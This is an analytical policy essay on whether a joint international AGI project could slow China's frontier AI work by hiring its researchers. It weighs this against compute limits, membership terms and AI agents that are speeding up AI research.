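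The project could afford the wages. Times Higher Education puts Silicon Valley packages at up to three times Chinese ones. If a good researcher in China costs an employer $150,000 a year (an invented figure) and the project pays three times that, 2,000 hires would cost $900 million a year. This is about 19 times the yearly budget of the Moscow centre for Soviet weapons scientists, but less than a thousandth of the $1 trillion that Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade. The difficulty is that Chinese employers could match the offers made to the people they most needed, and each rise in pay would give students another reason to enter the field.

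### How long replacement would take

If a joint project hired 2,000 of the roughly 10,400 NeurIPS authors in China, the pool outside it would return to its old size in about 3.4 years (2,000 ÷ 596). This assumes that nobody else leaves and that the only replacements are 596 new researchers a year, the number of Chinese AI doctorates that China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View* counts for 2025. The 10,400 figure assumes that the Carnegie Endowment's sample is representative.

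The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | New researchers per year | Years until the pool is back at 10,400 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 596 | 3.4 |
| Graduates need five years to mature, and none are partway there | None for five years, then 596 | 8.4 |
| Graduates need five years to mature, and earlier classes are partway there | 298, rising to 536 | 4.8 |
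| 3 percent of the pool leaves research each year | 596 | 6.4 |
| Higher pay attracts a fifth more entrants | 715 | 2.8 |
| 890 people a year with doctorates in other sciences switch to AI | 1,486 | 1.3 |
| China awards 3,000 AI doctorates a year | 3,000 | 0.7 |

The 8.4 years would apply only if the project also hired everyone who had graduated in the previous five years. Otherwise those graduates would keep gaining experience and begin to fill the gap at once. The 4.8-year figure is for that case, assuming that the class of five years ago was half the size of the 2025 class and that classes have grown steadily since.

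Higher pay would work slowly if it influenced only students. Someone who chose AI because of a pay rise would need four to six years to finish a doctorate, and in the basic case the pool would have recovered by then. People who already have doctorates in mathematics, physics or engineering could switch much faster. The 890 in the table are only 1 percent of the science and technology doctorates that China awards each year.

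The basic estimate of 3.4 years is probably too long, because the figure of 596 a year undercounts new doctorates. If the number of authors per paper stayed constant between 2022 and 2025, the number of authors working in China grew by about 2,400 a year, enough to replace 2,000 people in ten months. The conference's growth and students who publish there only once inflate the 2,400 figure. Still, in head count alone, the pool seems more likely to recover in about a year than in five years.

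Even after the pool returned to 10,400, it would be smaller than if nobody had hired from it. A single round of hiring would set growth back by only a few years. To stop growth, the project would also have to hire as many people as each new class adds. After ten years it would employ about 8,000 people at the lower estimate of doctorates and 32,000 at the higher one. At the pay assumed above, the larger staff would cost over $14 billion a year.

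### Paying institutes in China

A project could instead fund researchers where they are, as the Moscow centre did. None of the AI proposals is built around this, but Hausenloy and colleagues allow for a version of their consortium with up to ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. One could be in Shanghai, where its staff would need no visas and could live near their parents.

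But the institutes also train new researchers for the pool. A laboratory at Tsinghua with a foreign grant could take more doctoral students, who would be free to join ByteDance when they graduated. If a project funded 50 such laboratories and each produced two extra doctoral graduates a year, it would add 100 people to the yearly class, or about a sixth of the 596. Limiting the grants to senior staff might not help much, because the institute could spend the money it saved on students.

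Sponsors would have more control if they gave computing time instead of cash. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that researchers use remotely while its operators monitor what they run. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, so some of their researchers might value this access more than a pay rise. Sponsors could cut off a laboratory that broke the rules, but they could not stop it from using its own chips to apply what it had learned. The American government would also have to approve access that its export controls are meant to prevent.

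### Admitting China as a member

Forethought sets out the most detailed terms for states. The founding group would leave out Taiwan, partly to make it easier for China to join. Countries that gave up frontier training without joining would get cheap access to the models, some equity, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose that trade, and the project would press the countries that supply advanced chips not to sell to them.

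Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other founders a combined 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries that kept the rules, leaving 23 percent for later buyers. If China bought all of that 23 percent, the founders would still have 67 percent, just above the two-thirds needed for major decisions. Those decisions would also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, and China would not be a founder. China would give up its frontier projects to join an organisation where it could not block any decision the founders agreed on.

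Beijing seems unlikely to accept this while its companies are doing well. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American laboratory releases a leading model every few months, and a Chinese model with downloadable weights soon comes close to it. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine China and the United States jointly championing the consortium they propose, which would presumably give China a larger say, but they leave aside whether either government would agree.

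If Beijing did agree, it could close data centres and stop companies from training frontier models. The 10,400 could go on teaching and working on smaller models, and the number of doctorates China awarded each year would matter much less. This is the best reply to the replacement calculation, because a ban on frontier projects applies to next year's graduates as much as to this year's.

The pool would matter again if China later left the project and restarted frontier training, which it could do as soon as it had rebuilt its teams and gathered enough chips. Its researchers would have fallen behind in tacit knowledge about frontier training, which goes out of date, because only the project's staff would have been updating theirs. China's membership would therefore do more to contain new know-how than to contain what its researchers already know, at least if few of the project's staff were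 Chinese.

Beijing would probably want its own people on the staff, and they would learn what the others learned. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* argues that a multilateral project could hardly stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the idea a bad one. Forethought proposes encrypting the trained models and dividing them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds to agree. This would protect the models but not what engineers remember about building them.

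### Know-how that spreads without people

Papers and open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) spread expertise even when nobody changes jobs. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Returnees are too few to explain much of this change. A more likely cause is work by people already in China using published methods.

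A project that hired individuals would have no power over what everyone else published. A member state would have that power if the agreement covered open releases as well as training runs. None of the terms that Forethought sets for members requires them to restrict open releases below the frontier, and a ban would hurt Chinese companies that have built their reputations on open models.

Still, a downloaded model doesn't include the failed experiments that led to it. AI companies think this unpublished work is valuable. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the American company Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to internal data on its research. It then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

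### If only a few hundred people matter

The replacement calculation counts everyone who publishes at a conference, but a project might need to hire only the people who have trained frontier models. DeepSeek's Key Team has only 31 members, by the Hoover Institution's count. One recruiter thinks a dozen or so Chinese companies can still afford heavy pre-training. If each had a core team the size of DeepSeek's, China would have about 370 such people. If each had a team the size of Qwen3's, it would have about 2,100. Hiring the right 2,000 people could then remove nearly everyone in China with frontier experience.

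In that case, the speed of recovery would depend on how fast experienced engineers could train new ones. If 2,000 people had the experience and each could train one newcomer to their level every two years (both figures are assumptions), the group would double every two years.

- If the project hires 500, the other 1,500 can more than replace them within two years.
- If it hires 1,800, the remaining 200 have to double more than three times, which takes between six and seven years.

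Under these assumptions, 2,000 engineers would train 1,000 newcomers a year, so hiring a few people a year would achieve nothing. The project would have to hire nearly all the engineers at about the same time.

A joint project is very unlikely to hold a growing pool of researchers without Beijing's help. Even with official consent and little competition on pay, the centres in Moscow and Kiev took seven years to reach perhaps half of the senior Soviet weapons scientists. Engineers at Chinese AI companies are far better paid, and their government knows who they are. They are also spreading to other companies, as members of DeepSeek's Key Team have done.

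A smaller delay could still be worthwhile. Forethought argues that when AI is improving very quickly, being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable, because it would give developers time to deal with dangers. Hiring 500 of China's best engineers might give the leading project some of that time. But the benefit would fade as newcomers learned the work, so the project would need to know roughly when the period of rapid improvement was coming. China would probably treat the hiring as a hostile act and put more money into the teams that remained, which could make it a more determined rival.

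### Limits on computing power

Hausenloy and colleagues would enforce their ban more by controlling chips than by controlling people. They would prohibit any training run outside the consortium that used more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Cloud providers already track large jobs and could stop them. Member states would also restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that refused to join.

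They cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. The number may well be higher now. But even a few hundred organisations with large data centres are far easier to watch than 10,400 researchers, and the supply of chips doesn't grow when universities graduate another class. A limit on computing power would also hold back engineers who turned down a job with the project.

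Such limits become less effective as researchers find ways to train models with less computation. Suppose efficiency triples every year. After three years, a run at the legal limit would achieve what a run 27 times larger would have achieved at the start. To compensate, regulators would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²², and many more organisations could then break it. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall over time and might eventually become impractical.

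The size of the pool also matters because researchers who can't get large amounts of computing power have a strong reason to work on efficiency. The more of them there are outside the project, the faster a fixed limit is likely to lose its effect. A more modest use of inclusion would be to hire several hundred specialists in efficient training and keep their results secret, which might make a limit last longer even though most of the pool would remain outside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues see a related danger inside their consortium. Its safety research could produce methods that make much smaller models just as capable, so they would vet results before sharing them, even with member countries.

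### When AI does more of the research

All these calculations assume that people do the research. In November 2026, two reports suggested that this is becoming less true inside the leading American companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much of the company's own research its AI agents could do. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

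Noticing that a training run is going wrong is a tacit skill that engineers have mostly learned by watching many runs, and the agents are already good at it. A laboratory with such an agent needs fewer people with that experience. Some of the expertise that a joint project would hope to contain by hiring engineers would then be in the model, and anyone with a copy would have it too. Experienced people remain hard to replace for skills that the agents still lack, such as writing inference code.

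The second report was METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small team from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

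Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would mean for researchers. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment. A model's capability depends on both the amount of computation used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computation grows no faster than before, progress on methods has to go more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, so Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods in turn come from both researchers' labour and the computation they use for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour:

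- To go twice as fast with the same computation for experiments, a company needs 2² = 4 times the labour.
- To go three times as fast, it needs 3² = 9 times the labour.

New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present boost at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. Cotra compares a tenfold boost to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day in the outside world, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect through hiring, no matter how many people it added.

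If Cotra is right, the number of researchers in a country is already a poor measure of how fast its leading laboratories can advance. Tadepalli (2026) disagrees about the cause, arguing in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once added computation for experiments is counted. A company has a strong incentive to provide more of this computation when its researchers become more productive. METR's team was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, but computation for experiments is a separate input. The public can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

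Tadepalli uses a model in which progress on methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, which gives a rough idea of how much China's larger number of researchers matters. If every NeurIPS author counts equally, China has 10,400 units of labour and the United States about 8,700.

| Change, with everything else equal | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| China's 10,400 authors instead of America's 8,700 | 10% faster |
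| A joint project hires 2,000 of China's 10,400 | 11% slower |
| Twice as much computation for experiments | 37% faster |
| AI makes labour ten times as productive | 3.5 times as fast |

In this model, the United States could make up for China's larger number of authors with about 24 percent more computation for experiments. Hiring 2,000 researchers away from China would slow China down by far less than access to the best AI research agents could speed it up. The model is crude because it treats a doctoral student and the head of a training team as equal, and each country as one laboratory. But those flaws would have to be very large for the hiring to have a greater effect than the agents.

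Head counts will therefore lose importance first at companies with both the strongest models and the computing power to run many copies of them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one commentator's guess that AI companies use their systems with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders. A university group in Hefei with a few dozen chips can't run models on that scale, so its progress still depends mostly on its people. Chinese companies are in between, with capable models of their own but less access to advanced chips than their American competitors. As long as China has to make up for a shortage of chips, its large pool of researchers may be worth more to it than an equal number would be to the United States.

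Automation would affect the three forms of inclusion differently. If a project had the best research agents, some researchers would join for access to them, which no Chinese employer could match, even if the pay was ordinary. But if agents took over junior engineers' work, Chinese laboratories could also fill gaps faster, and the two years a newcomer needs in the earlier example might shrink to a few months. Funding institutes would become riskier, since a small group with good agents and enough computation could do work that now takes a large team.

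A student who starts a doctorate in China in 2026 will usually finish between 2030 and 2032. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings as a sign that AI could be improving itself with little human help as early as 2027. If that happens, the universities' ability to replace researchers will matter much less than who controls the chips and the strongest models. If Tadepalli is closer to the truth, people will stay important for longer, but much of the speed-up will still come from computation for experiments, which Tadepalli concludes regulators should limit. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would then need to cover the computing power companies use for research as well as the large training runs that Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to ban.
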